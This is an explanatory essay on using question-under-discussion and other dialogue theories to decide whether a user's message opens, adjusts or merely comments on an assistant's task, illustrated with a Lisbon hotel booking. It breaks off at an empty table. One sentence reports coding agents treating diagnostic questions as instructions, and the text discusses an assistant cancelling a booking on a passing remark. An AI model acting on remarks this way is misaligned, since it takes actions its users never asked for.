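# Using questions under discussion and other theories of dialogue to track what a user wants from an AI assistant

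## What must an assistant decide when a new message arrives?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person in conversation. Most current assistants run on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People rarely put everything they want into one message. They make a request, ask about the results, change a detail, complain, move to another subject and come back. Each time a message arrives, the assistant has to work out how that message affects the current task.

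A turn is one message from the user or the assistant, together with any actions the assistant takes in it. The task state is what the assistant should currently be doing and the requirements it should meet. A user's turn can open a task, adjust the current one, or comment. A comment leaves the task state unchanged but can still call for a reply. For example, if someone planning a trip asks what time a museum closes, the assistant should answer without changing the plan.

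A short conversation about a hotel contains all three effects. Only the user's turns are numbered below. The assistant replies after each one, and by turn 2 it has suggested a specific hotel.

| Turn | The user's message | Likely effect on the task state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Find me a hotel in Lisbon, 12 to 14 May, under 150 euros." | Open |
| 2 | "Is breakfast included?" | Comment, possibly adjust |
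| 3 | "Actually, make it three nights." | Adjust |
| 4 | "That one looks a bit dated." | Adjust or comment |
| 5 | "What does the train to Porto cost?" | Open or comment |
| 6 | "Maybe Sintra instead? No, keep Lisbon." | Comment |

Turn 1 clearly starts a task, since none exists yet and the message gives an instruction with a city, dates and a price. Turn 3 clearly changes that task. It is also an instruction, it begins with "actually", which often signals a change, and it concerns the length of the stay, for which the assistant already has a value. The messages leave open whether the stay now ends on 15 May or starts on the 11th, and whether 150 euros is the price per night.

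The other four are harder. In turn 2 the user may just want a fact, or may be about to rule out every hotel without breakfast. Turn 4 contains neither a question nor an order, but people choosing a hotel rarely mention its decor for no reason. The user could be asking to see another hotel, or could be grumbling about a room they will book anyway. Turn 5 might be the start of planning a second journey, a passing question, or the first sign that the user would rather stay in Porto. In any of these cases, the assistant should keep the hotel search open, since a user who raises a second task hasn't necessarily dropped the first.

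A human reader can easily tell that the user suggests Sintra in turn 6 and then drops it, so Sintra is a rejected proposal and Lisbon is still an active requirement. But the word "Sintra" stays in the text that the model reads from then on. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted proposed changes like this one into otherwise identical conversations with eight models. Average accuracy fell by 8.06 percentage points when the user rejected the change and by 5.55 points when the user accepted it.

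### What the mistakes cost

An assistant that mistakes an adjustment for a new task discards requirements that still apply. After turn 3, it would search for a three-night stay without the city or the price limit, and the user would have to repeat both. The reverse mistake is to apply old requirements to a new task where they don't belong, as when an assistant answers turn 5 by listing hotels in Porto under 150 euros. Clearing every requirement at each new task would not solve this, because some requirements carry over. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) gives the example of a user who first looks for a restaurant and then wants to book it, which changes the task but not the city.

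If an assistant mistakes an adjustment for a comment, it ignores the change, and the user still gets a room for two nights. Tack and colleagues built conversations in which the user reveals details gradually, revises them and switches tasks. On school mathematics problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0 per cent when it received the whole problem at once and 80.5 per cent after six such changes. The drop reflects both longer conversations and changing requests, so it can't be attributed to missed changes alone.

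The remaining mistake is to act on a remark. The assistant makes this mistake if it reads turn 4 as an instruction and cancels a reservation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports a similar mistake in coding agents, which sometimes treated diagnostic questions as instructions.

The assistant must decide whether it is sure enough of what the user wants to act. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants a change, *a* the harm from making an unwanted change, and *b* the harm from failing to make a wanted one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a* from acting and *pb* from holding off, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose *b* is 4 in some unit of annoyance. If the assistant responds to turn 4 by showing a second hotel, *a* is perhaps 1, and it should act at any probability above 0.2. If it responds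 by cancelling a reservation, *a* may be 36, which raises the threshold to 0.9. The same message can therefore be enough evidence to show a hotel but not to cancel a reservation. The assistant can also ask the user, which is sensible when asking would do less harm than the expected harm of either acting or holding off.

A change can also arrive while the assistant is still working. *Richard* (2026) describes a voice assistant that distinguishes a revision from an independent request. When the user revises a running task, the system records the change but finishes the current attempt under the old version, then waits for the user to confirm before it carries out the new one. This adds a step for the user, but lets them tell whether the system has only noted a change or has applied it. Cancelling raises a separate problem, because stopping the work does not undo a booking that has already gone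 through.

### Where the lines fall

Other researchers divide users' turns more finely. Tack and colleagues separate revealing a detail ("I am vegan") from revising one (New York becomes Brooklyn). Both count as adjustments here because both change the requirements the assistant should follow. Every transition in their test changes something, so the test can detect when an assistant misses a change, but it has no turns designed to detect when one acts on a mere remark. *TRIP-Bench*, a travel-planning test by Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), adds users who return to an earlier version of a plan, switch between two itineraries or merge them. An assistant can follow these adjustments only if it still has the requirements that were replaced.

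*Intent Speaks Louder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the scheme most similar to open, adjust and comment. It sorts users' turns into six kinds. Initiate starts a new goal, and Amend updates an ongoing task ("Could we focus on Southeast Asia instead?"). Repair challenges something the assistant got wrong, Supply provides information, and SetRegister sets the assistant's role or manner. GroundAccept covers thanks, acceptance and requests simply to continue. Initiate roughly corresponds to open, GroundAccept to comment, and the other four to adjust.

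Parts of the hotel conversation fit this mapping poorly. Wang and colleagues count a message as Repair only if the user says explicitly that the assistant failed, and "a bit dated" is not that explicit. Turn 2 fits even less well, because none of the six labels covers a factual question about the current task that doesn't change the task. An annotator would probably have to label it Amend or Initiate. This hardly matters for a chatbot that only writes text, since it only has to answer the question, but it matters a good deal for an assistant that can book and cancel rooms.

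Wang and colleagues also measured how much each kind of turn depends on context by removing parts of that context and checking how much harder the user's actual words became for a language model to predict. Removing the earlier conversation affected Amend turns most, while GroundAccept turns were especially sensitive to the removal of the assistant's last message. A classifier that uses only the new message therefore misses much of the evidence.

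### Why grammar does not settle the matter

Orders tend to open or adjust tasks, while questions and statements tend to be comments. The linguist Craige Roberts (2015), in *Introduction to Pragmatics*, describes a strong correlation across languages between the grammatical form of a sentence and its use: people typically assert with declaratives, ask with interrogatives and direct with imperatives. The correlation allows many exceptions, and turn 4 may well be one.

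The study of these exceptions goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) treats speaking as a way of acting. A speech act is what a person does in saying something, such as requesting, promising or warning. Austin called the way a speaker means the words their illocutionary force. "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction, a command or a threat, and neither its content nor its grammar determines which. John Searle later described indirect speech acts, in which a speaker performs one act by performing another. The standard examples, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry, are "Can you pass the salt?", a question that serves as a request, and "You're standing on my foot", a statement that serves as a demand.

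According to Searle, the salt question works because it is about a condition for making the request. There is no point in asking for the salt if the listener cannot reach it. "Can you find something newer?" would work the same way with an assistant. Turn 4 is closer to the foot example, since it reports something unwelcome that the listener can fix.

Turn 2 is different because the user's question may show what they want without being a request. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who asks a smoker "Do you intend to quit?" The speaker probably hopes for a yes, but isn't necessarily suggesting that the smoker quit. To make an indirect request, a speaker must intend the listener to recognise it as a request, and must make that intention discernible. The philosopher Rod Bertolet goes further and argues that supposed indirect speech acts are only signs of what the speaker wants.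 An assistant can distinguish such signs from requests without settling this dispute. "Is breakfast included?" is fair evidence that the user likes breakfast, so the assistant has a good reason to mention breakfast when describing the next hotel, but only weak grounds for dropping every hotel that doesn't serve it.

### Common ground

Whether an intention is discernible depends on the participants' common ground, which is what they mutually accept for the purposes of the conversation. Stalnaker (2002) traces the term to lectures by the philosopher Paul Grice. Two people can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty tells Fred and Barney in separate emails that she will be in town tomorrow. Both men now know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she writes one message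 to both of them, her visit becomes common ground between the two men.

To accept something, in Robert Stalnaker's sense, is to treat it as true, which a person can do without believing it. This makes the idea easier to apply to a program, since people disagree about whether programs have beliefs. After turn 1, the city, the dates and the price limit are common ground. The hotel on the screen becomes common ground once the assistant has shown it, so the user can call it "that one" in turn 4. If the assistant had shown three hotels, it would have been unclear which one the user meant.

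Suppose that after turn 2 the assistant restricts its search to hotels with breakfast but doesn't tell the user. The restriction shapes every later result, but it isn't common ground, so the user has no chance to object. The assistant could fix this with one sentence, such as "I'll look only at places with breakfast, unless you'd rather I didn't."

A shared stock of facts is not enough to represent a task. In the encyclopedia entry on common ground, Barney promises to mow the lawn. If the record gains only the fact that he will mow it, nothing distinguishes his promise from a prediction. Some theorists have therefore added a to-do list, which commands update, and a stack of questions, which questions update. The entry objects that these additions are ad hoc. For an assistant they seem closer to necessary, because "the user wants a hotel in Lisbon" can remain true long after the assistant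 has booked one and should stop looking.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test whether a program can recognise the effect of a turn by comparing its labels with those of human experts. Raw accuracy can mislead when some kinds of turn are rare. In the chat logs that Wang and colleagues used, Supply made up 1.9 per cent of the labelled turns, so a program could miss every one and lose only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. The mix of turns also varies between collections. Extensions of an earlier task account for 57.0 per cent of user turns in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), while new requests after the first account for 40.4 per cent of user messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025).

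The F1 score deals with one label at a time. Precision (*P*) is the share of the turns the program labels "adjust" that really are adjustments. Recall (*R*) is the share of the real adjustments that the program finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For the Supply label, the program that Wang and colleagues tested had a precision of 0.704 and a recall of 0.891, which gives an F1 of 0.786. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

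Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two people mark 100 turns as "adjust" or "not adjust", and each uses each label half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If they agree on 80 turns, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each person instead marks only ten turns as "adjust" and they still agree on 80 turns, then they never mark the same turn as "adjust". Chance agreement rises to 0.82, and kappa falls to about −0.11.

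Wang and colleagues' program reached a macro-F1 of 0.875 and a kappa of 0.82 against expert labels. Its most common error was labelling Amend turns as Initiate, which happened in 10.3 per cent of the turns that the experts had labelled Amend. Opening and adjusting are evidently hard to tell apart, even for a program that sees the whole conversation up to and including the turn. The figures are limited, as in most work of this kind, because the program and the experts followed the same rulebook and nobody asked the users what they had meant.

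### Three families of theory

The question-under-discussion model treats a conversation as a joint inquiry and interprets each turn by its bearing on a question, spoken or unspoken, that the participants are currently trying to answer. Taxonomies of dialogue acts label what a turn does, such as requesting, informing, correcting or thanking. One of them, DAMSL, describes each utterance along several dimensions at once. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) applies it to conversations between people and AI systems. Theories of coherence relations describe how a later utterance relates to an earlier one, for example by elaborating on it, correcting it or contrasting with it.

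## How does the question-under-discussion model describe a conversation?

*Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012; first circulated in 1996) describes conversation as a cooperative game in which the players try to find out what the world is like. The two kinds of move are questions, which set goals, and assertions, which help to reach them. Roberts leaves requests aside, so her original model covers exchanging information but not carrying out tasks.

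Nobody has to say the question under discussion (QUD) aloud. If someone is staring into an empty fridge and a friend says "There's a bakery on the corner", the friend is answering the question "Where can I get food?", even though nobody asked it. *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing* (Fu, 2025) compares several models that apply the idea to written text.

### How a question divides the possibilities

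The model builds on Stalnaker's common ground, which is what the participants in a conversation all accept. Many complete descriptions of the world, which philosophers call possible worlds, are compatible with the common ground. Together these form the context set, which shrinks as the participants accept more assertions. If it shrank to a single world, they would have answered what Roberts calls the Big Question, "What is the way things are?" In practice people ask much smaller questions, usually ones that bear on something they want to do.

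Roberts treats a question as a set of alternatives that the participants have to judge true or false. If a user asks, "Which of hotels A and B has a room?", the alternatives are that A has a room and that B has a room. Each can be true or false regardless of the other, so the question divides the context set into four cells, and every possible world in the set falls into exactly one of them.

| Cell | After "A has one" | After "At least one of them does" | After "I like trams" |
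|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a room | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Only A has a room | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Only B has a room | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Neither has a room | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |

"A has one" removes the two cells in which A is full. It is a partial answer, which Roberts defines as one that establishes whether at least one particular alternative is true or false. A complete answer establishes this for every alternative, leaving one cell. "Neither" is therefore a complete answer, although it makes both alternatives false. With *n* independent alternatives there are 2ⁿ cells, so the same question about five hotels has 32.

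"I like trams" is informative, but it rules out no answers to the question of which hotels have rooms, because a person could like trams whatever the answer is. But suppose the question is instead which hotel the user prefers, and both participants know that only A is near a tram stop and that the user cares about nothing else. Then "I like trams" amounts to choosing A. Roberts allows for this by counting what an assertion implies together with the common ground.

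"At least one of them does" fits Roberts's informal explanation of a partial answer but not her formal definition. It rules out the last cell, which is enough under the informal explanation. The formal definition requires it to settle whether A has a room or whether B has one, and it settles neither. A reviewer raised the same problem with the exchange "Who brought dessert?" "Mary or John did." In an afterword to *Information Structure*, Roberts (2012) agrees that such a reply should apparently count as a partial answer.

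### The stack of questions

Roberts uses a stack, a list from which the newest item comes off first, to hold the questions that the participants have accepted but not yet answered. The question on top is the immediate question under discussion.

People often answer a large question by way of smaller ones. One question entails another if every complete answer to the first also completely answers the second. "Which of hotels A and B has a room?" entails "Does A have a room?", which makes the latter a subquestion. A strategy of inquiry is a plan for answering a question through a set of subquestions. The assistant follows one in this exchange, in which the user accepts each answer:

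| Speaker | Move | Stack afterwards, newest question last |
|---|---|---|
| User | "Which of hotels A and B has a room?" | Which has a room? |
| Assistant | "Let me start with A." | Which has a room? Does A? |
| Assistant | "It has one." | Which has a room? |
| Assistant | "Now B." | Which has a room? Does B? |
| Assistant | "B is full." | Empty |

The last answer clears two questions at once, because the common ground now contains everything needed to answer the original one.

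A question goes onto the stack when the participants accept it, and accepting it commits them to trying to answer it. If the listener refuses the question, the common ground includes the fact that someone asked it, but the stack stays the same. A complete answer to a new question, combined with the common ground, must also at least partly answer each older question on the stack.

A question comes off the stack when the common ground supplies an answer or when the participants find that they cannot practically answer it. They can also drop a question once they have answered an older one beneath it. In Roberts's example, two people are discussing what kinds of seafood John will eat. One asks whether he is allergic to clams, but then it emerges that he keeps kosher, so they no longer need to know about the allergy. Similarly, a user who books hotel A as soon as the assistant finds a room there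 has no reason to wait to hear about hotel B.

The clams example also shows how loosely a question can connect to the one below it. If John is allergic, he won't eat clams, which partly answers the question about seafood. If he isn't, he might still avoid them for another reason. Roberts links the two questions by supposing an unspoken one between them, "What reasons would John have for not eating clams?"

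"Is breakfast included?", turn 2 of the Lisbon conversation, works in the same way. It helps to answer "Which hotel should we book?" if the unspoken question linking the two is "What reasons would the user have for not booking this one?" In that case, the user is treating breakfast as a possible requirement. If the user is only curious, the question has nothing to do with the choice of hotel. Under the model, the assistant needs to find out which of these is the case, and it can't tell from the words alone.

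Roberts defines an assertion as relevant if it at least partially answers the question on top of the stack, and a question as relevant if it belongs to a strategy for answering that question. Cooperative speakers try to make every move relevant in this sense.

By this standard, turn 5 ("What does the train to Porto cost?") breaks the rules unless the fare affects the choice of a Lisbon hotel. Roberts acknowledges that people change the subject in the middle of a discussion and may not return to it. She regards these cases as violations that confirm the general rule, but an assistant still has to handle them.

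### Stress, background and unspoken questions

Much of the evidence for unspoken questions comes from the words that speakers stress. If someone asks "Who did Mary invite?", the reply "Mary invited NOBODY" sounds natural, while "MARY invited nobody" sounds wrong because it suits a different question, "Who invited nobody?" To find the question that a sentence fits, a listener can replace the stressed part with a question word. "I need a room in LISBON" fits "Where do you need a room?", and "I need a room for TWO" fits "How many people do you need a room for?" A voice assistant could use this cue, but typed messages mostly lack it, apart from occasional capitals or italics.

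At-issue content is the part of an utterance that addresses the question under discussion. Suppose the assistant asks what kind of room to look for and the user replies, "My husband, who's vegetarian, would like a balcony." The balcony is at issue and the husband's diet is background. Anyone who answered "No, he wouldn't" would be disputing that he would like a balcony. The background survives when the sentence becomes a question. Someone who asks "Would your husband, who's vegetarian, like a balcony?" still takes his diet for granted. Linguists call content that survives like this projective. Beaver, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Questions Under Discussion*, use the framework to connect research on projective content with research on how speakers organise information.

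Background information can still be important. The husband's diet has no bearing on the choice of room, but it matters if the user asks for a restaurant an hour later. An assistant that kept only at-issue content would have lost the information about his diet.

Speakers also take for granted things that nobody has told the listener. Listeners can silently add to the conversational record whatever an utterance needs to make sense. Roberts calls this accommodation, a term she takes from the philosopher David Lewis. In her example, a gossip asks, "Isn't it shocking that Mary has run away from home?" Listeners who didn't know that Mary was gone will usually carry on as if they did.

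People accommodate questions too. If the assistant has just listed four hotels and the user writes, "My train home leaves at six in the morning", the assistant can infer the unstated question "Which of these is near the station?" This works only if the missing question is clear and nobody objects. The assistant should say what it has assumed, as with an unannounced restriction to hotels with breakfast, for example by asking, "Shall I stick to hotels near the station?"

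### Ginzburg's gameboards

Roberts keeps one record for the whole conversation. The linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, who independently developed a theory of questions under discussion, gives each participant a separate record, called a dialogue gameboard. Its central parts are the facts the participants agree on, the questions they can currently discuss, and the latest move (Lücking, Ginzburg and Cooper, 2024). The gameboard holds only public information, while each participant's private beliefs and plans belong to a separate mental state.

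An exchange from recorded speech shows why acceptance matters. One person says they have been at university, the other asks which, and the first answers "Cambridge." The questioner repeats "Cambridge" and then asks what subject they studied. As Lücking and colleagues explain, the repetition adds nothing about the university but shows that the questioner accepts the answer. Only then does the answer become an agreed fact and the question come off the list. An assistant that replies to turn 3 with "Three nights, then" gives the user the same kind of evidence that it has registered the change.

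Łupkowski and Ginzburg (2016) set out the steps for a longer exchange. A asks whom they should invite tomorrow, and B responds by asking who will agree to come. B can do this because the first question depends on the second, in that knowing who would come helps them decide whom to invite. B's question now takes priority. When A names three people and a possible fourth, that assertion raises the question of whether it is true, since B could dispute it. B says "I see", which accepts the assertion and adds it to the facts. Every question that the facts now resolve comes off the gameboard. That leaves A's original question, which B addresses by suggesting Jelle, one of the people A named.

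Łupkowski and Ginzburg differ more sharply from Roberts in how they treat unwelcome questions. In another of their examples, A asks whom B is meeting next week, and B replies, "What's in it for you?" After a little more back-and-forth, B says, "Oh, OK, Jill," although A never repeated the question. If the record held only accepted questions, it would contain no question for "Jill" to answer. Łupkowski and Ginzburg conclude that the question goes onto B's gameboard as soon as A asks it. It comes off unanswered if B says "No comment" and A accepts that. The same approach would handle a user who ignores the assistant's question about which part of Lisbon they prefer, then writes "Near the river" three turns later.

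Ginzburg's questions are also only partially ordered, which means that some have no ranking relative to each other, whereas a stack places every question above or below every other. When B hesitates to answer, the question A asked and the question of whether B wants to discuss it have equal priority. After turn 5, the questions about the Lisbon hotel and the train to Porto could likewise be unranked relative to each other, and the user's next message might concern either. A partial order fits an assistant's situation better than a stack does, but it gives the assistant less help in deciding which question an ambiguous message addresses.

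### A table for unsettled proposals

Farkas and Bruce (2009), in *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions*, focus on what happens between a speaker making a move and the others accepting it. Their record of a conversation contains the common ground, a separate list of each speaker's public commitments, a "Table" (a stack of matters raised but not settled), and the future common grounds that the current moves are meant to lead to.

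Suppose Anne says, "Sam is home." She is now publicly committed to this, and the sentence goes on the Table. The conversation is heading towards a common ground in which Sam is home, but Ben has to agree first. He can do so by saying "Yes", nodding or even staying silent, although Farkas and Bruce consider silence the weakest way of agreeing. The sentence then leaves the Table and its content joins the common ground.

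If Anne asks "Is Sam home?" instead, she commits herself to nothing, and the conversation can move towards either answer. Ben can settle the question with "No, he isn't" as easily as with a yes. The same words in reply to Anne's assertion cause what Farkas and Bruce call a conversational crisis, because she and Ben now have contradictory commitments. Farkas explains in *The Grammar of Polarity Particles in Romanian* that any common ground containing both statements would be inconsistent, so the conversation has no acceptable future until one speaker backs down or they agree to disagree. Romanian marks the difference between the two replies with the particle *ba*, which a speaker can use to contradict the statement that Ana has left, but not to answer no when someone asks whether she has.

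Romanian also has a particle, *oare*, for questions that the listener need not answer. Farkas and Bruce include an unchanged common ground among the acceptable futures for these questions. "I wonder what the train to Porto costs" is somewhat similar in English, and an assistant that answers it has no reason to press the user for a decision.

The Table handles turn 6 well ("Maybe Sintra instead? No, keep Lisbon"), even though Farkas and Bruce designed it for statements and yes-or-no questions. The user puts Sintra on the Table and then takes it off, so it never reaches the common ground. Roberts similarly separates the moves people make from the moves they accept. She keeps rejected moves on record because people may need to refer back to them when they deny or correct something.

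Turn 3 is harder for both theories, since a user who changes two nights to three takes back something that both sides had accepted. In Roberts's model, the common ground can only grow, which she admits is a simplification. Farkas and Bruce allow people to withdraw commitments but treat this as a departure from the normal course of a conversation, even though users who are still making up their minds do it often.

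### Replies that settle nothing

Some good replies fail Roberts's test of relevance. In an example from a 2010 paper by Mandy Simons, Roberts and others, which the afterword quotes, someone asks, "Is it going to rain?" and gets the answer "It's cloudy." Clouds make rain more likely but don't guarantee it, so the reply rules out neither yes nor no. The paper proposes that a reply should count as relevant if it changes the probability of an answer.

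Roberts accepts that the definition may need some change but is reluctant to weaken it much. Relevance is the main limit on what a speaker can reasonably mean, and she wants the most restrictive theory that fits the evidence. She has a point, because almost any remark shifts some probability slightly, so the weaker definition would exclude very little unless it set a minimum size for the shift.

Agha and Warstadt add replies that leave the question unresolved, including ones that offer two possibilities joined by "or" and ones that present an answer only as possible. They point out that people can shorten these replies. If someone asks "Does A have a room?" and hears only "Possibly", they have to take the missing words from that question. This suggests that the reply addresses the question asked, rather than some other, unspoken question, as a defender of the strict definition could say.

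The user's remark in turn 4, "That one looks a bit dated", resembles "It's cloudy". It suggests that the user is more likely to turn the hotel down, but the user hasn't said so. The weaker standard suits an assistant better here, because the assistant has to estimate how likely the user is to want a change before deciding whether to act.

### Inventing a question to fit

Turn 4 also raises a more basic difficulty, because what the user meant depends on which unspoken question the turn answers. The user is probably asking for another hotel if the question is "Will this hotel do?", but only commenting if it is "What do you think of the decor?" If we decide what the user meant first and then pick the question to match, the question doesn't explain our interpretation.

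In *Questions Under Discussion and the Semantics/Pragmatics Divide*, Grindrod and Borg (2019) make this charge of circularity against theories that use unspoken questions to determine what a sentence literally says. According to one such theory, "Stokes is ready" says that Stokes is ready to bat when the question is "Who is ready to bat?" and that he is ready to bowl when the question is "Who is ready to bowl?" When nobody has asked either question, the theorist is tempted to choose whichever one produces the meaning listeners already hear, even though the question was supposed to explain that meaning.

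These theories also need the unspoken question to be very precise. In one account of knowledge, whether "John knows that Claire stole the diamonds" is true depends on whether the question is who stole them or what Claire stole. Grindrod and Borg doubt that speakers usually have such exact questions in mind, and think that anyone who says they do should provide evidence. They also think that stress indicates which question a speaker is answering but does not establish it as the question under discussion. They accept using the framework to explain stress and how one conversational move follows another, but object that others have extended it beyond that purpose.

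Working out a task from a user's message is closer to the uses they criticise, because the aim is to find out what the user meant. The assistant can reduce the risk of circularity by identifying the likely question before it interprets the message. Before turn 4, the assistant has shown a hotel to someone who asked for one, so "Will this hotel do?" is already open, and nothing has raised the decor as a separate topic. If the message then fits the expected question badly, that is evidence against the guess.

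Roberts offers another limit on invention, which she calls Retrievability. A cooperative speaker must have good reason to expect that the listener can work out what they mean, so the speaker can't depend on a question the listener can't identify.

This still doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *What are you talking about?*, Schäfer, Lemke and colleagues (2023) estimate the probability of different unspoken questions from questions that non-experts supply. For the sentence "Susie lifts the lid of the abandoned teapot", their estimates are 48 per cent for "What is happening?", 21 per cent for "What does Susie do?" and 8 per cent for "What does Susie lift the lid of?" People evidently don't choose at random, but an assistant that assumed the most popular question would be wrong about half the time. It would do better to consider several candidate questions and, if they would lead to different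 actions, ask the user.

### Talk that is not inquiry

People usually have aims in conversation beyond finding out what the world is like. The user in Lisbon wants information about hotels in order to find somewhere to sleep. Roberts recognised from the start that these practical aims, which she calls domain goals, influence which questions people take up. In the afterword, she adds each participant's goals to the conversational record, including goals the others don't share.

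Her example of unshared goals is a hostile witness in court. A lawyer asks whether the accused took money from his firm, and the witness replies that he regularly wrote cheques to cover his expenses. This answer might seem complete coming from a cooperative speaker, but the lawyer knows that the witness wants to reveal as little as possible and so keeps asking.

Another of Roberts's examples is closer to what an assistant does. A nurse tells a patient not to eat on the morning before a test, and the patient asks, "May I drink water?" The nurse has given an instruction, so there is no earlier question for the patient's to help answer. The patient's question is still relevant, because the patient needs to know what the instruction covers in order to follow it. Roberts suggests a wider definition, under which a move is relevant if it promotes a goal that the participants have accepted, such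 as answering a question. She presents this as an idea worth exploring and does not work it out in detail.

Even with the wider definition, the assistant has to distinguish what is relevant to a task from what changes it. The patient's question is directly relevant to the nurse's instruction but doesn't change it. Likewise, a user's question about breakfast may be relevant to the hotel search without changing it.

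## How can a theory of questions be extended to tasks?

The question-under-discussion model has no obvious place for a request like "Find me a hotel in Lisbon," which neither asks for information nor supplies any. AnderBois's guest lecture *The QUD Model of Discourse* (2013) lists this among the model's limitations. It also leaves open how to combine the questions that people are trying to answer with their other goals. Linguists have responded by adding goals to the record of the conversation. Some builders of dialogue systems have instead broken tasks down into questions.

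### Goals in the conversational record

Roberts adds goals to the conversational record, ranking practical goals above conversational ones and putting each participant's goals in order of priority. She calls the move that people typically make with an imperative a direction, which proposes a goal to the listener. Listeners who accept the goal add it to their own and revise their plans. They drop it when they achieve it, find that they can't, or no longer have the larger goal behind it. For example, if a user has asked an assistant to find a hotel for a conference and then writes "The conference is off", the search can end even though the user didn't mention the hotel.

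The linguist Paul Portner gives each participant a to-do list instead. In his theory, the meaning of an imperative is a property for the listener to acquire, such as having found the speaker a hotel. An accepted imperative adds that property to the listener's list, and a rational listener tries to acquire as many of the listed properties as possible. A property on its own is neither true nor false, which explains why nobody replies "That's false!" to "Take the A-train."

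In *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, Roberts (2023) keeps the idea that imperatives express properties but organises the resulting goals into plans. An assistant needs that organisation because a plain list would contain "find a hotel in Lisbon" and "spend under 150 euros" as separate items, without showing that the price limit lapses when the user gives up on the hotel.

Roberts also argues that an imperative does not always tell the listener to do something. In one of her examples, someone asks what a landlady's demands are, and the answer is "Pay your rent by Monday." The speaker is reporting the landlady's demand, and only the question makes this clear. Similarly, if an assistant asks what the hotel wrote in its email and the user answers "Cancel by Friday or pay in full", the assistant should not treat the answer as an instruction to cancel.

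### A stack of purposes

Computer scientists had already put questions and tasks into a single structure. In *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986), Grosz and Sidner divide a conversation into segments, each with a purpose, such as getting someone to fix a flat tyre or believe a fact. The speaker must intend the listener to recognise this purpose. A compliment meets this requirement because it works only if the listener recognises it as one. Shouting "boo" to frighten someone doesn't, because it can work even if the listener has no idea what the speaker intended.

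One purpose dominates another if achieving the second helps to achieve the first. For example, choosing a hotel dominates finding out whether one serves breakfast. Some purposes must be achieved before others, as when the user has to settle the dates before the assistant can book a room. Grosz and Sidner argue that nobody could list every purpose a conversation might have, but that listeners only need to recognise these few relations between purposes. This approach suits a general-purpose assistant, whose designers can't list its tasks in advance.

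The participants' attention forms a stack. Each item holds the purpose of one segment and the things prominent in it. A new segment goes on top if its purpose serves that of the segment just before it. If it serves an older purpose, the items above that purpose come off first. Suppose the hotel and the train to Porto both serve a holiday in Portugal. When the user asks about the fare in turn 5, the hotel comes off the stack and the train goes on, so the "it" in "Book it" would now most naturally refer to the train.

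The hotel search isn't over, though. Grosz and Sidner keep a complete record of purposes separate from the stack, and they complain that other researchers had confused the two. An assistant that kept only the stack would forget the hotel search as soon as the user asked about the train.

### Turning a task into questions

*Information states and dialogue move engines* (Larsson, Cooper and colleagues, 2000) describes GoDiS, an experimental dialogue system that first acted as a travel agent. GoDiS keeps a record of the conversation based on Ginzburg's gameboard. Larsson developed the approach further in his doctoral thesis, *Issue-Based Dialogue Management* (2002).

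GoDiS has a ready-made plan for each thing it can do. The plan for a flight enquiry lists questions about details such as the destination, month and price class, and ends with an instruction to tell the user the price. A plan can also end in an action. Ljunglöf and Larsson's *A Grammar Formalism for Specifying ISU-based Dialogue Systems* gives a plan for changing a number in a phone book, which is to find out whose number it is, which of their numbers to change and what the new number is, and then to change the entry. The user's requirements are thus answers to the questions in a plan.

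The system's record, which Larsson calls its information state, has a private part and a part that it assumes the user shares. After turn 1 of the hotel conversation, it might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan (private) | Steps still to come | Ask which part of Lisbon; propose hotels |
| Agenda (private) | What to do next | Ask which part of Lisbon |
| Facts (shared) | What both sides have accepted | Lisbon, 12 to 14 May, under 150 euros |
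| Issues (shared) | Questions still to resolve | Which hotel? |
| Actions (shared) | Requests still to carry out | Find a hotel |
| Latest move (shared) | Who did what last | The user made a request |

The 2000 version of GoDiS had one list of open questions. Larsson and colleagues suspected they would need two, and the thesis uses one for questions that a short reply such as "Near the river" can answer at that moment and another for wider issues. The original GoDiS only gave out information, so it didn't need a list of actions, but an assistant that makes bookings needs one to record what it has agreed to do.

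A temporary field holds material that the user may not have understood or accepted yet. If the user has misunderstood, the system can delete that material without changing the rest of the record.

Each update rule has conditions and effects. After every message, the system works down its list of rules, applies the first one whose conditions hold and starts again from the top. When no rule applies, it stops and chooses what to say. Under the rule for answers, if the user answers the question on top of the stack, the system removes the question and adds the resulting fact to the shared record. For example, if the user answers "Where do you want to go?" with "Paris", the system adds the fact that the destination is Paris.

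### Unstated questions and unstated tasks

GoDiS can accommodate a question that nobody has asked. In a recorded Swedish conversation, a travel agent asks which month the customer wants to travel. The customer says early April, then adds, "as cheap as possible". The remark makes sense because the agent was going to ask about the price anyway. In such cases, GoDiS searches its plan for a question that the remark would answer, moves that question onto the stack and applies the usual rule for answers. The same remark would be baffling from someone asked what time they will collect a child from a friend's house, because no plan contains a suitable question.

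The same customer began by saying only "flights to Paris". At that point the agent has no plan to search, because the customer hasn't said what they want. GoDiS then has to work out the task as well as the questions:

| Step | What GoDiS does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
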